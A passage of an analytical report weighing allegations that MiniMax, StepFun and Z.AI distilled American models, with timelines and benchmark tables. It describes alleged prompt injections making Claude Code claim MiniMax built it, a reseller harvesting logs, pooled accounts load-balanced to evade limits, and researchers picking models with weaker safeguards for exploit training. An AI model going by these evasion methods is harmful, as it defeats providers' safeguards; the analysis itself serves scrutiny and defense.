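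The agencies also allege that MiniMax used prompt injections to try to convince Claude Code that MiniMax had made it. A prompt injection is text slipped into a model's input to make the model follow instructions other than its operator's. The agencies do not say why MiniMax wanted this or whether it worked.

One possible reason is that MiniMax was training a model on Claude's answers. Such a model may learn to introduce itself as Claude, which would embarrass MiniMax, and answers in which Claude called itself a MiniMax model would avoid the problem. Or MiniMax may have wanted to pass Claude off as its own product, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing. Its engineers may also have been trying to get around restrictions in the tool.

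Businesses that build products on Claude through the API often rename it, and Anthropic allows this, so renaming alone is not suspicious. But Claude Code is Anthropic's own product and comes with its own instructions, so overriding them is more unusual. The allegation suggests that MiniMax was hiding where its answers came from, but it is weak evidence that MiniMax trained on them.

### Gemini 3 Pro came out after M2

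Google released Gemini 3 Pro three weeks after MiniMax released M2, so MiniMax cannot have used it to train the original M2. The table lists MiniMax's releases alongside the relevant American ones.

| Date | American model | MiniMax model |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | |
| 15 October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | |
| 27 October 2025 | | M2 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | |
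| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | |
| 23 December 2025 | | M2.1 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | |
| 12 February 2026 | | M2.5 |

M2.1 fits better. MiniMax would have had five weeks to collect answers from Gemini 3 Pro and use them in post-training, which is tight but possible. M2.5 would have allowed more time, but much of the work on it probably fell in early 2026, after the period the agencies describe. If "M2" means the whole series, as "V3" and "R1" may in the charge against DeepSeek, the timing of Gemini 3 Pro is no longer a problem.

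Google launched the first Gemini models in December 2023 and had withdrawn them by late 2025, so MiniMax could not have been sending requests to "Gemini 1" at the time. It might have used answers that it or someone else had saved earlier, or the agencies may have got the name wrong. The other two fully named models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were available months before M2 came out and could have contributed to the original version.

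### Anthropic's 13 million exchanges

Anthropic said in February that MiniMax had targeted agentic coding and the use and coordination of software tools. It identified the company from request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests, and found that the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could follow the campaign from data collection to launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

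Anthropic named neither the new Claude model nor the MiniMax model. The MiniMax model must have come out by 23 February, the date of the disclosure, so the main candidates are M2, M2.1 and M2.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and M2.1 are probably the best match. The agencies also mention the 24-hour switch, and they would probably have listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 among MiniMax's sources if MiniMax had moved half its traffic to either. They list neither, but they do list "Claude Opus" without a version number. Opus 4.6 came out only a week before M2.5, too late to contribute much to that model, though MiniMax could have switched to Opus 4.6 anyway.

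The switch is weaker evidence of copying than it sounds, because changing models can be as simple as changing a name in a program's settings, and plenty of ordinary customers do it on the day of a release to get the best model. It shows that someone at MiniMax was following Anthropic's releases closely and that the company could redirect a lot of traffic quickly. An engineering department that used Claude to write software might have done much the same.

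The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code internally. That work involves agentic coding and tool use, the two skills Anthropic says the campaign targeted. Claude Code sends a new request after almost every step, so the number of requests grows quickly. If 250 MiniMax employees had each generated 500 requests per working day, they would have reached 13 million in 104 working days, or about five months. Internal programming could therefore account for a good part of the total, but probably not all of it unless it went on for a long time. Anthropic has not said how long the campaign lasted.

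Anthropic's best answer is that the requests did not look like normal use. It said the volume, structure and focus of the prompts in all three campaigns it disclosed that day pointed to deliberate extraction, with coordinated accounts sending variations of the same request tens of thousands of times. Engineers fixing their own software would not produce that pattern. But Anthropic published only one example, which it called an approximation. That example was about data analysis, a skill Anthropic listed for Moonshot but not for MiniMax. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 13 million exchanges were repetitive requests like these and how many were everyday programming.

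### The alleged shell company

In September, Anthropic alleged that MiniMax had built its own transfer station, or grey-market reseller of American models, through a shell company. The shell company has no obvious links to MiniMax and does not disclose its owners. It sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's.

Anthropic states as fact that MiniMax controlled the reseller, but doesn't explain how it found the connection. It is more cautious about the purpose, writing that the evidence "suggests" MiniMax set up the service to harvest customers' exchanges and train on them. It does not report seeing MiniMax save any exchanges or use them for training. The report also gives no dates or number of exchanges for MiniMax, though it gives both for five other companies.

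The choice of models on sale is weak evidence for that inference. Customers in China can buy MiniMax's models directly, while Claude and GPT are hard to get, so a reseller that only wanted to make money might well offer the same selection. Selling MiniMax's models too could also have revealed the service's connection to the company. MiniMax might even have set up the service to supply its own engineers with Claude Code.

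Still, MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets in June 2026, and a newly listed company would be taking a big risk to profit from discounted tokens. Training data is a more convincing motive. Other resellers reportedly sell logs of their customers' conversations, and a lab that owned a reseller would get such logs for free.

If Anthropic is right about the purpose, this method would also be much harder to detect than the campaign it described in February. The requests would come from programmers working on real problems, so they would lack the repetition that Anthropic relies on to recognise distillation. To detect it, Anthropic would have to find out who owned the reseller and what happened to the logs.

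### What MiniMax has told investors

MiniMax does not appear to have publicly answered Anthropic or the agencies. It published its interim results in late August, six months after Anthropic's first accusation, and the review of the business and its prospects does not mention distillation. The company also reported that it had no material contingent liabilities at the end of June, meaning no significant debts that it would owe only if something happened later, such as losing a lawsuit. This reflects MiniMax's view of its legal exposure at the time and is not evidence of whether it trained on Claude's outputs.

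MiniMax has contested other accusations in its filings. In December 2025, it denied in its listing document that Hailuo AI had infringed the copyrights of major American film studios, according to MLex's *MiniMax rejects Hollywood copyright claims as it pushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025).

Investors put little pressure on MiniMax to respond. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* reported that MiniMax's shares rose 5.5 per cent to HK$886.50 on the morning after Anthropic's first accusation, after falling more than 13 per cent the day before. By 27 August they had fallen to HK$314, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026). Much of that fall had come by early July, when almost half of the company's shares were about to become tradable, and Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 pushed the price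 down further.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the American accusations on 9 September. It called them groundless and said that some American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry defended distillation as a normal practice and did not address the claims about Claude Code.

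## StepFun: the least-known company on the list

StepFun gets one sentence in the advisory's company profiles. It is also the only one of the six that Anthropic did not name in either of its 2026 disclosures. StepFun allegedly used the outputs of American models to improve Step 4, but it does not appear to have released a model under that name.

### A supplier to phone and car makers

Jiang Daxin, a former global vice president at Microsoft, founded StepFun (Jieyue Xingchen in Chinese) in Shanghai in 2023 and is its chief executive. In January 2026 Yin Qi, who co-founded the AI company Megvii, became chairman and took charge of strategy and technical direction, according to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026).

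Few people use StepFun's products by name. Its chat app was not among the ten most popular AI apps in China in March 2026, and the company has stopped advertising an earlier role-playing app. Most of its users reach its models through other companies' devices. StepFun says its models are on more than 42 million devices and serve nearly 20 million people a day, and its partners include the phone makers OPPO, Honor and ZTE, according to DoNews. 李 (2025) reported in *阶跃星辰发布新一代基模Step 3 将面向全球开源* that StepFun also developed an AI system for car cabins with Geely. In July 2026 it introduced Step Edge, a set of models that run on the phone or in the car, so sensitive data can stay on the device (IT之家, *阶跃星辰发布Step Edge端侧模型全家桶，瞄准手机等终端AI应用*, 2026).

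StepFun is still a small business, but it has raised a great deal of money. It earned nearly 500 million yuan (about $74 million) in 2025 and expected about 1.2 billion yuan in 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). It raised more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026 from Tencent, the venture firm 5Y Capital and others, then nearly $2.5 billion in May from a group that included ZTE and several phone component and assembly companies.

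Some of StepFun's investors are government-owned. Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment joined a round in December 2024 and announced a wider partnership with StepFun the following July. The Hong Kong government's investment company took part in the May 2026 round. These shareholdings are weak evidence for the view of the NSA, CISA and FBI that the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. They give officials a closer view of StepFun, but a minority investor does not normally know which models a company's engineers are querying.

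In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that StepFun could apply to list in Hong Kong as early as 8 June, at a valuation of up to $12 billion, or about 68 times its expected revenue for the year. StepFun had already become a joint-stock company and dismantled its offshore holding structure to prepare. On 10 June, DoNews reported that the application was still expected.

### From Step 3 to Step 5

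StepFun has let anyone download most of its main models since Step 3.

| Model | Announced | Parameters (active) | Available to download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | July 2025 | 321 billion (38 billion) | July 2025 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 196 billion (11 billion) | February 2026 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | May 2026 | 198 billion (11 billion) | May 2026 |
| Step 5 Preview | 20 September 2026 | 600 billion (27 billion) | 15 October 2026 |
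| Step 5 | 1 December 2026 | 600 billion (27 billion) | not at launch |

StepFun released Step 3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Step 3.7 Flash has the same licence, according to NVIDIA. Step 3.7 Flash, which adds image reading to Step 3.5 Flash, was StepFun's leading open-weight model when the agencies published their advisory. Twelve days later, StepFun announced Step 5 Preview, which handles a million tokens at once and, by StepFun's account, costs an eighth as much per task as Claude Opus 5 (StepFun's *阶跃发布旗舰模型 Step 5 Preview* (2026)).

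Step 3.5 Flash matters most to the accusation, because StepFun must have done much of its post-training in the months when it was allegedly collecting American outputs. The company's technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), shows that it did the pre-training itself, on 17.6 trillion tokens with a cluster of 4,096 Nvidia H800 chips. By the rule of thumb used above for DeepSeek's V3, that took

6 × 11 billion × 17.6 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

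or about a third of the computation for V3. At the speed DeepSeek got from the same type of chip, StepFun's cluster could have finished in about ten days.

The report compares the model with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both of which the agencies list among StepFun's alleged sources.

| Test | Step 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 100.0 |
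| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 87.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 83.5 | 87.0 | 92.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 74.4 | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 51.0 | 59.3 | 54.0 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 88.2 | 92.5 | 85.5 |

StepFun claimed performance "on par with frontier models". That is fair for mathematics and short programming problems, but the model was clearly behind on repairing real software. The agencies do not list mathematics, its best subject, among those they say StepFun copied. This does not rule out copying in the other subjects, since a model trained on another model's outputs often remains weaker than the original.

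StepFun says its post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on 871,000 examples. These contained 7.23 billion tokens, less than 0.05 per cent of the amount used in pre-training. The company then used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, and used them to generate examples for training a single combined model. It says it drew on public data, users' sessions and text written by AI models.

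Its section on that data names one outside model, DeepSeek-R1, which StepFun used to discard research questions that a good model could answer without searching. It does not identify the models that wrote the synthetic examples. For coding, StepFun says it built 50,000 practice environments from more than 15,000 public software projects and used automatic tests to check the solutions. A company can do all of this without an American model, but it could also run Claude in the same environments and keep the solutions that passed.

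*Step 3.5 Flash* also acknowledges that the model can be inconsistent about its identity, particularly in long conversations or on unfamiliar subjects. Training on another model's answers can cause this, but so can training on ordinary web pages, which have included many chatbot conversations for years.

### Nine alleged teachers and a missing student

The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that between late 2025 and early 2026 StepFun distilled data from nine models to improve Step 4's coding and agentic functions. Four are Claude models (Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) and five are OpenAI's (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1, the Codex version of GPT-5.1, and the Pro and Mini versions of GPT-5). The agencies don't give a separate count of exchanges or tokens for StepFun.

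All nine models listed for StepFun came out between August and December 2025, so the dates don't raise the problems they do in the lists for DeepSeek and MiniMax. The agencies also give exact version numbers, whereas in their charges against Alibaba and MiniMax they wrote "Claude Opus" without one. Whoever compiled this list seems to have had good records of which models StepFun used.

The student model is harder to find. In June 2026, months after the alleged copying, DoNews wrote that StepFun had so far released only the Step 1 to Step 3 series. StepFun's Hugging Face page, *Step-5-Preview*, lists no open-weight collection between Step 3.7 Flash and Step 5 Preview. LLM Reference's *Step Models by StepFun*, a third-party catalogue that also covers closed models, lists nothing between them either.

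StepFun may have started a model under the internal name "Step 4" and released it as Step 5 Preview, perhaps because many Chinese companies avoid the number four, which sounds like the word for death. In that case the American data would have been at least seven months old when the model came out, and StepFun would have had time to replace much of it. Alternatively, it may have abandoned Step 4 and used the data for something else. The dates fit Step 3.5 Flash better, but if that was the model, either the agencies got the name wrong or StepFun changed it.

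Outsiders can download Kimi K3 and MiniMax's M2 and compare them with the American models they were allegedly copied from. They cannot do this with Step 4 because it was unreleased, which the agencies do not mention. However, if Step 4 was an internal name, the agencies probably learned it from a source other than StepFun's public announcements, such as intercepted messages, an informant or the text of the requests themselves. That would make the charge more credible, but the agencies have not explained where the name came from.

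StepFun could plausibly have targeted these skills because it, like its competitors, had a commercial reason to want better agentic functions. It sells software that operates phones on a user's behalf, and in December 2025 it released Step-GUI, a family of models that can work in more than 200 apps.

### Pools of employee accounts

According to SecureWorld, the agencies' other specific claim is that StepFun reached the American models through pools of employee accounts with "load-balanced sessions", a method for which they single it out. Load balancing means that software spreads requests across the accounts so that none reaches its limit while others sit idle. The agencies describe this as a new technique that MITRE ATLAS, a standard catalogue of attacks on AI systems, does not yet include.

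Such a pool would make the most expensive models much cheaper to use. OpenAI charged $120 per million tokens for GPT-5 Pro's output through its API, so a billion tokens would have cost $120,000. A premium subscription offered the same model for $200 a month, with usage limits. This price difference may be why GPT-5 Pro is on StepFun's list.

Accounts belonging to employees would also tie the activity to StepFun more firmly than traffic from a reseller, which mixes many customers' requests. But they are weaker evidence of what StepFun did with the answers. A software company that wanted coding assistants for its engineers, and could not legitimately buy them in China, might share subscriptions in this way. GPT-5.1 Codex, a model built for programming, would be an obvious choice. As with MiniMax's use of Claude Code, this would be distillation only if StepFun trained on the answers.

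StepFun also used at least two of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, for comparison with its own model. *Step 3.5 Flash* marks which competitors' scores StepFun obtained by running the tests itself, and these include scores for both models. The tests covered programming contests and tasks that require searching the web with tools, so they would have produced coding and agentic requests during the alleged period. Comparisons with the best models do not explain GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two cheap models on the list. Developers often use cheap models for bulk work such as sorting and grading text, so StepFun could have used them to prepare training data or to run an ordinary product.

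StepFun continued to publish such comparisons. Its September 2026 announcement reported that Step 5 Preview had spent about 22 hours speeding up code for an Nvidia chip and did slightly better than Claude Opus 5 on the same task. In another test, StepFun gave Step 5 Preview a day to improve a small Qwen model's mathematics, using training data labelled by an "annotator" that Step 5 Preview could reach through an API. The Qwen model's score rose from 53.3 to 60 per cent, matching Claude Opus 5's result. StepFun did not identify the annotator. If it was an AI model, the test was a small case of automated distillation, but it is not evidence that an American model supplied the labels.

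### What Anthropic's silence can show

Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure did not name StepFun, although it came near the end of the alleged period, when StepFun would have been using Claude for several months. Anthropic was willing to accuse a company of a fairly small campaign, since it named DeepSeek that day over just 150,000 exchanges. StepFun may have taken less than that from Claude, or Anthropic may not yet have noticed the activity or traced it to StepFun. Anthropic may also have known and decided not to publish.

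StepFun could have benefited from a campaign without attracting much attention. The first set of post-training examples for Step 3.5 Flash included only 37,240 multi-step coding tasks for agents. A hundred accounts, each completing a dozen such tasks a day, could produce about that many in a month. There is no public evidence that StepFun obtained those examples from Claude, but a company might want only that much data. A hundred engineers with busy accounts would look much like a hundred ordinary customers, especially if software kept each account below its limit.

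StepFun's absence from the September report is weaker evidence about the period of the alleged copying, because Anthropic detected the distillation cases in that report after February. The agencies' information about StepFun seems to end in about early February. The newest model on their StepFun list is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the list omits Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. A company still collecting data for a coding model after that date would have had good reason to switch to Opus 4.6.

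Anthropic described the cases in its report as "examples of the most notable and novel threat activity" it had found, not as a complete list. But it included Xiaomi over about 400,000 exchanges, so it would probably have mentioned a much larger StepFun campaign if it had traced one in the spring or summer of 2026. StepFun's absence is therefore modest evidence that the company did not go on to copy Claude on the scale alleged against Alibaba or Moonshot.

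It does not cover the five OpenAI models, whose records Anthropic does not have. OpenAI is best placed to confirm or weaken this part of the charge, but its February letter to House members reportedly concerned DeepSeek.

The agencies' charge may not be fully independent of Anthropic, even for StepFun. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate, and it could have given them unpublished information about StepFun's use of Claude.

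StepFun, like the other five companies, did not respond when The Next Web asked about the advisory. If it goes ahead with a Hong Kong listing, it may have to address the accusation in its listing document, where companies must disclose material risks.

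## Z.AI: the GLM models and the most recent allegations

The agencies allege that Z.AI was distilling American models until mid-2026, a few weeks before it released a new flagship model, whereas most of their charges concern 2025. The dates are easier to check than those for most of the other companies because Z.AI has told investors how it made the flagship.

### From a Tsinghua laboratory to the stock exchange

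Zhipu, a Beijing company, adopted the name Z.AI for use abroad in July 2025. It grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group in Tsinghua University's computer science department, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Its English legal name was still Knowledge Atlas Technology in June 2026 but had changed to Z.AI Co., Ltd. by late August. Anthropic calls the company Zhipu.

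Its private backers include Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan. Alibaba therefore owns part of three of the five other accused companies. Investment companies owned by local governments in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu also put money into Zhipu in March 2025.

The US Commerce Department had added Zhipu and several subsidiaries to its Entity List two months before those investments and 20 months before the advisory, saying they were helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. Suppliers anywhere in the world now need an American licence to send the company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and the department normally refuses, so Zhipu can't buy Nvidia's advanced chips through ordinary channels. The listing doesn't stop Zhipu from selling its models or anyone else from downloading them.

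Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, a day before MiniMax. It raised HK$4.3 billion and set aside 70 per cent for developing models, according to 數碼港 (2026), the Hong Kong technology park where Zhipu has an office. Its market value passed HK$52.8 billion ($6.8 billion) that day and had grown about fourteenfold, to $95 billion, by June. Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI's Stock Soaring* (2026) reported that the shares rose 32.8 per cent on 15 June. Zhipu had just launched GLM-5.2, and Washington's export order had just led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. Zhipu also announced plans that month for a second listing in Shanghai, according to 葉's *美AI巨頭指控中企竊取模型 智譜AI逆勢崛起擬雙重上市* (2026).

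The business behind that valuation is small but growing fast. Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports first-half revenue of 954 million yuan ($142 million), five times the figure a year earlier. The company spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development, more than twice its revenue, and lost 2.07 billion yuan.

Z.AI now earns 86.5 per cent of its revenue from customers who use its models over the internet, mainly for coding. A year earlier, it earned 85 per cent by installing models on customers' own computers. Z.AI has roughly doubled its average API price since the start of the year and still sold far more.

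### From GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.3

| Model | Announced | Parameters (active) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion (32 billion) | MIT |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | about 750 billion (40 billion) | MIT |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 750 billion (40 billion) | MIT |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | about 750 billion (40 billion) | Z.AI's own |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 320 billion (18 billion) | MIT |

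Z.AI also released GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller model with 106 billion parameters, according to VentureBeat's *Chinese startup Z.ai launches powerful open source GLM-4.5 model family*. GLM-4.6, 4.7 and 5.1 came out between the models in the table. GLM's score on Artificial Analysis's general index rose from 32 with GLM-4.6 to 60 with GLM-5.3, about eleven months later.

GLM-5 is twice the size of its predecessor. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by Zhipu and Tsinghua, describes two changes that kept the cost down. One is a form of sparse attention that DeepSeek, a competitor, had developed and published. Z.AI used it openly, and nobody objects to that.

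The other change was to reinforcement learning. When a model is trained on long tasks, some attempts finish in a minute and others take an hour, so a system that waits for the whole batch leaves chips idle. Z.AI instead used one set of chips to keep generating attempts while another set trained the model on the finished ones.

GLM-5.2 can work with a million tokens at once and costs customers the same as GLM-5.1, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. In June it ranked second for front-end coding on Code Arena, a public leaderboard, and cost about a sixth as much to run as closed American models.

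According to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI charges $1.40 per million tokens GLM-5.3 reads and $4.40 per million it writes, or $18 to $168 a month for a coding subscription. The model's licence is nearly identical to the MIT licence but adds a condition for businesses that sell access to models, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

Z.AI says it has used more than 100,000 Chinese chips for inference, or running finished models for customers. 葉 reports that the company has adapted its GLM-5 models to Huawei's Ascend and other chips since February. Inference is less demanding than training, so this is not evidence that Z.AI trained GLM on Chinese chips.

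Z.AI certainly does a lot of training of its own. It built GLM-5.3-Flash on a new design and pre-trained it on about 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used above for DeepSeek's V3, that took

6 × 18 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about as much as V3 itself.

### The agencies' claim about GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8

The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. According to SecureWorld, the purpose was to develop chain-of-thought reasoning. SecureWorld does not name a particular GLM model in its report of the allegation.

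The Z.AI profile is the only one of the six that quantifies the copying, but the agencies use the same phrase, "billions of tokens", for the total copied by all six companies since late 2024. Either Z.AI was responsible for a large part of that total, or the agencies used the phrase loosely in both places.

"Billions" of tokens is consistent with Anthropic's figures for Z.AI. Anthropic counted over 3.4 million exchanges. At 1,000 tokens each, those would total over 3.4 billion tokens, and exchanges with long reasoning usually run to several thousand tokens each. The agencies and Anthropic both name Opus 4.8, so the agencies may have relied on Anthropic for the Claude half of the charge.

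The GPT-5.5 half looks more independent, but perhaps not entirely. Anthropic says that Z.AI used Claude to grade answers from another American lab's top model. Z.AI would have had to send Claude those answers, so Anthropic could have found some of the other lab's text in its own records. Anthropic doesn't name the lab, and OpenAI has published nothing about Z.AI that would settle the matter.

### Collecting, cleaning, grading and writing tasks

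In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but not Zhipu. That week, Zhipu was publicly asking for help with a shortage of computing power, Yicai Global reported. In its September report, Anthropic alleges that Zhipu used Claude for several tasks, which could have affected GLM in different ways.

In the first, Zhipu allegedly rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days in June to record the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in this pipeline, far fewer than the 151 million it attributes to Alibaba. But DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for R1's final round of fine-tuning, and StepFun started Step 3.5 Flash's post-training with 871,000. If most of Zhipu's exchanges produced a usable example, ten days would have given it nearly enough for a whole stage of training.

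The accounts also averaged about 280 requests each per day, compared with fewer than six for the accounts that Anthropic says carried Moonshot's customer requests. The agencies tell American companies to look for this kind of heavy use.

Zhipu allegedly also used Claude to clean the reasoning it had collected in bulk, putting it into a consistent form for training. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days and says most of them were for cleaning. A single training example may therefore account for several exchanges, one to obtain the reasoning and others to clean it, and Zhipu got less new material from Claude than the 3.4 million total suggests.

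Anthropic's numbers are hard to reconcile. It says the 770,609 exchanges passed through the "cleaner", but most of 3 million would be more than 1.5 million. Perhaps there was more than one cleaning step.

Zhipu also allegedly had Claude grade model outputs and decide which training data to keep. Companies can use such grades for training or just to measure a finished model. Z.AI states on its download page, *GLM-5.3*, that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged GLM-5.3's answers on one benchmark. From the outside, such requests would look much like grading for training. Anthropic says it saw Claude's scores used to filter training data, which goes beyond measurement, but it doesn't say how many exchanges this involved.

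Finally, Claude allegedly wrote practice tasks, supplied solutions and helped with testing. Anthropic is more cautious about how this work was used, saying that Zhipu "likely" used it throughout its training.

### The dates point to GLM-5.3

Z.AI opened GLM-5.2 to users on 13 June, according to 東方財富網's *Anthropic最强模型被禁 智谱宣布新模型全量开放* (2026). Anthropic's full count covers 17 days in June and July. If those days were consecutive, the earliest they could have begun is 15 June, two days after the launch. If there were gaps, some of the exchanges could have come earlier in June, but Z.AI would have had very little time to train on them before the launch.

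The agencies' charge could more easily apply to GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 was out by 1 June, when MiniMax launched M3 as a rival to it, and the agencies wrote only "by mid-2026", without specifying when Z.AI started. Z.AI could have used data it collected in the spring to train GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.3 is a much better fit. Z.AI says it has the same design and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, and the only difference is a month of additional post-training. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) dates the launch to 14 August. Z.AI would have had Claude's outputs in time to use at least some of them, whether that month fell soon after GLM-5.2's launch or just before GLM-5.3's. The new model's gains also all came from post-training, where such outputs are most useful.

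The table compares the two models with Claude Opus 4.8, the alleged teacher, using results from the GLM-5.3 download page.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 81.0 | 88.2 | 85.0 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 58.0 |
| Toolathlon Verified (tasks using many tools) | 59.9 | 73.0 | 76.2 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, rating) | 1508 | 1769 | 1588 |
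| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 78.1 |
| ExploitGym (flaws exploited in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 120 |

Z.AI ran many of the tests itself, but Artificial Analysis ran GDPval-AA and also found a large improvement.

GLM-5.3 beat Opus 4.8 on five of the six tests. A model trained only to imitate Opus 4.8's answers would be unlikely to outperform it that often, so Z.AI probably also used another method, such as reinforcement learning or training on a stronger model's answers. Z.AI could still have benefited a good deal from using Claude to write tasks and grade answers.

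Z.AI attributes the gains to reinforcement learning on long practice tasks. In its half-year results, it describes AI agents that turn real professional work into tasks, other agents that check whether each task can be solved, and automatic tests that reward a correct result. It says GLM generates these tasks to train its next version, with considerable human help. Anthropic says Claude was doing some of this work. Both accounts could be true, and nobody outside Z.AI can tell how much of the improvement came from each.

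Z.AI is also moving from supervised fine-tuning towards on-policy distillation (OPD), according to the results. DeepSeek used this method to combine its V4 specialist models. It normally needs teacher models that the company can run itself, so using the term doesn't amount to admitting that Z.AI distilled Claude or GPT.

### The cyber claim

Anthropic's most serious allegation is that Zhipu tried to copy American models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic says that shortly before GLM-5.3's release, Zhipu's researchers built practice challenges from public records of known flaws, had the other American lab's top model solve the challenges, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

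According to Anthropic, the researchers first tried Fable, but its safeguards made the results worse and they eventually gave up. They then chose Opus 4.6 and the other lab's model "expressly because" they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July, so the researchers most likely tried it in July or early August.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows the researchers' reasons. It may have read them in the requests, since people often tell a model why they want something done. The story is good publicity for Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic also concedes that Zhipu found an older Claude model easier to use for this purpose, an admission it had no commercial reason to make.

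On the GLM-5.3 download page, Z.AI calls these skills "emergent" and says they "developed faster than we expected" as it increased post-training. If Anthropic is right, Z.AI deliberately trained the model for them. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can train for a skill and still be surprised by the result. Z.AI also told investors that security work was the natural next step after coding.

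The test results are consistent with Anthropic's account but don't confirm it. GLM-5.3 exploited more than three times as many flaws as GLM-5.2 on ExploitGym, while its score for finding flaws rose much less. Practice on exploitation challenges could produce that pattern, but so could general training on long coding tasks, since exploiting a flaw takes many more steps than finding one. Fable 5 exploited 247 flaws, about twice as many as GLM-5.3.

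Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's parameters for about two weeks while it tested the model's safety. It says that only verified security researchers get access to the most sensitive cyber functions, a rule that is much harder to enforce on downloaded copies, which users can modify, than on Z.AI's own service. It also says that by the end of June, it and outside security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, which it has been reporting to China's national databases.

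In October, Anthropic again accused Zhipu of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, according to *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026). Anyone could already download GLM-5.3 by then. Anthropic also said that new safeguards had cut how much reasoning distillers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent.

### Z.AI's silence

Z.AI does not seem to have responded to the agencies or Anthropic, or to have issued a stock-exchange statement on the allegations. It published its half-year results in late August, before the agencies or Anthropic had named it, and did not address the allegations there. The Ministry of Commerce defended the Chinese companies a day before Anthropic published its claims about Z.AI, so it could not have been responding to those claims.

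## How the six companies stand in open-weight AI

When the agencies published their advisory on 8 September 2026, anyone could download the leading model of every company on the list, though this had been true for only two weeks. Alibaba had released a Max model for download for the first time in early August, and Z.AI had published GLM-5.3's parameters on 25 August, three days earlier than expected, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

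Moonshot and Z.AI had the most capable of these models. DeepSeek was far cheaper than either. DeepSeek and StepFun attached the fewest conditions to their models. The scores below are from Artificial Analysis's general index.

| Company | Leading model | Index score | Licence for the parameters | Price per million output tokens | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 44 (June) | open; its successor V4.1-Flash is under MIT | $0.87 | 10.9 million downloads of R1 by September 2025 |
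| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 57 (July) | Moonshot's own; larger sellers of access need an agreement | $15 | Cursor, DoorDash and Thinking Machines have used Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | – (seventh in late September) | open, text-only version | – | other developers build on the smaller Qwen models |
| MiniMax | M3 | 44 (June) | non-commercial | – | $73.9 million from businesses and developers in the first half of 2026 |
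| StepFun | Step 3.7 Flash | – | Apache 2.0 | – | StepFun models on more than 42 million devices |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.3 | 60 (August) | Z.AI's own, close to MIT | $4.40 | GLM-5.2 among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in June |

A dash marks a missing figure. The evidence in the last column is too mixed to support a ranking.

### Capability

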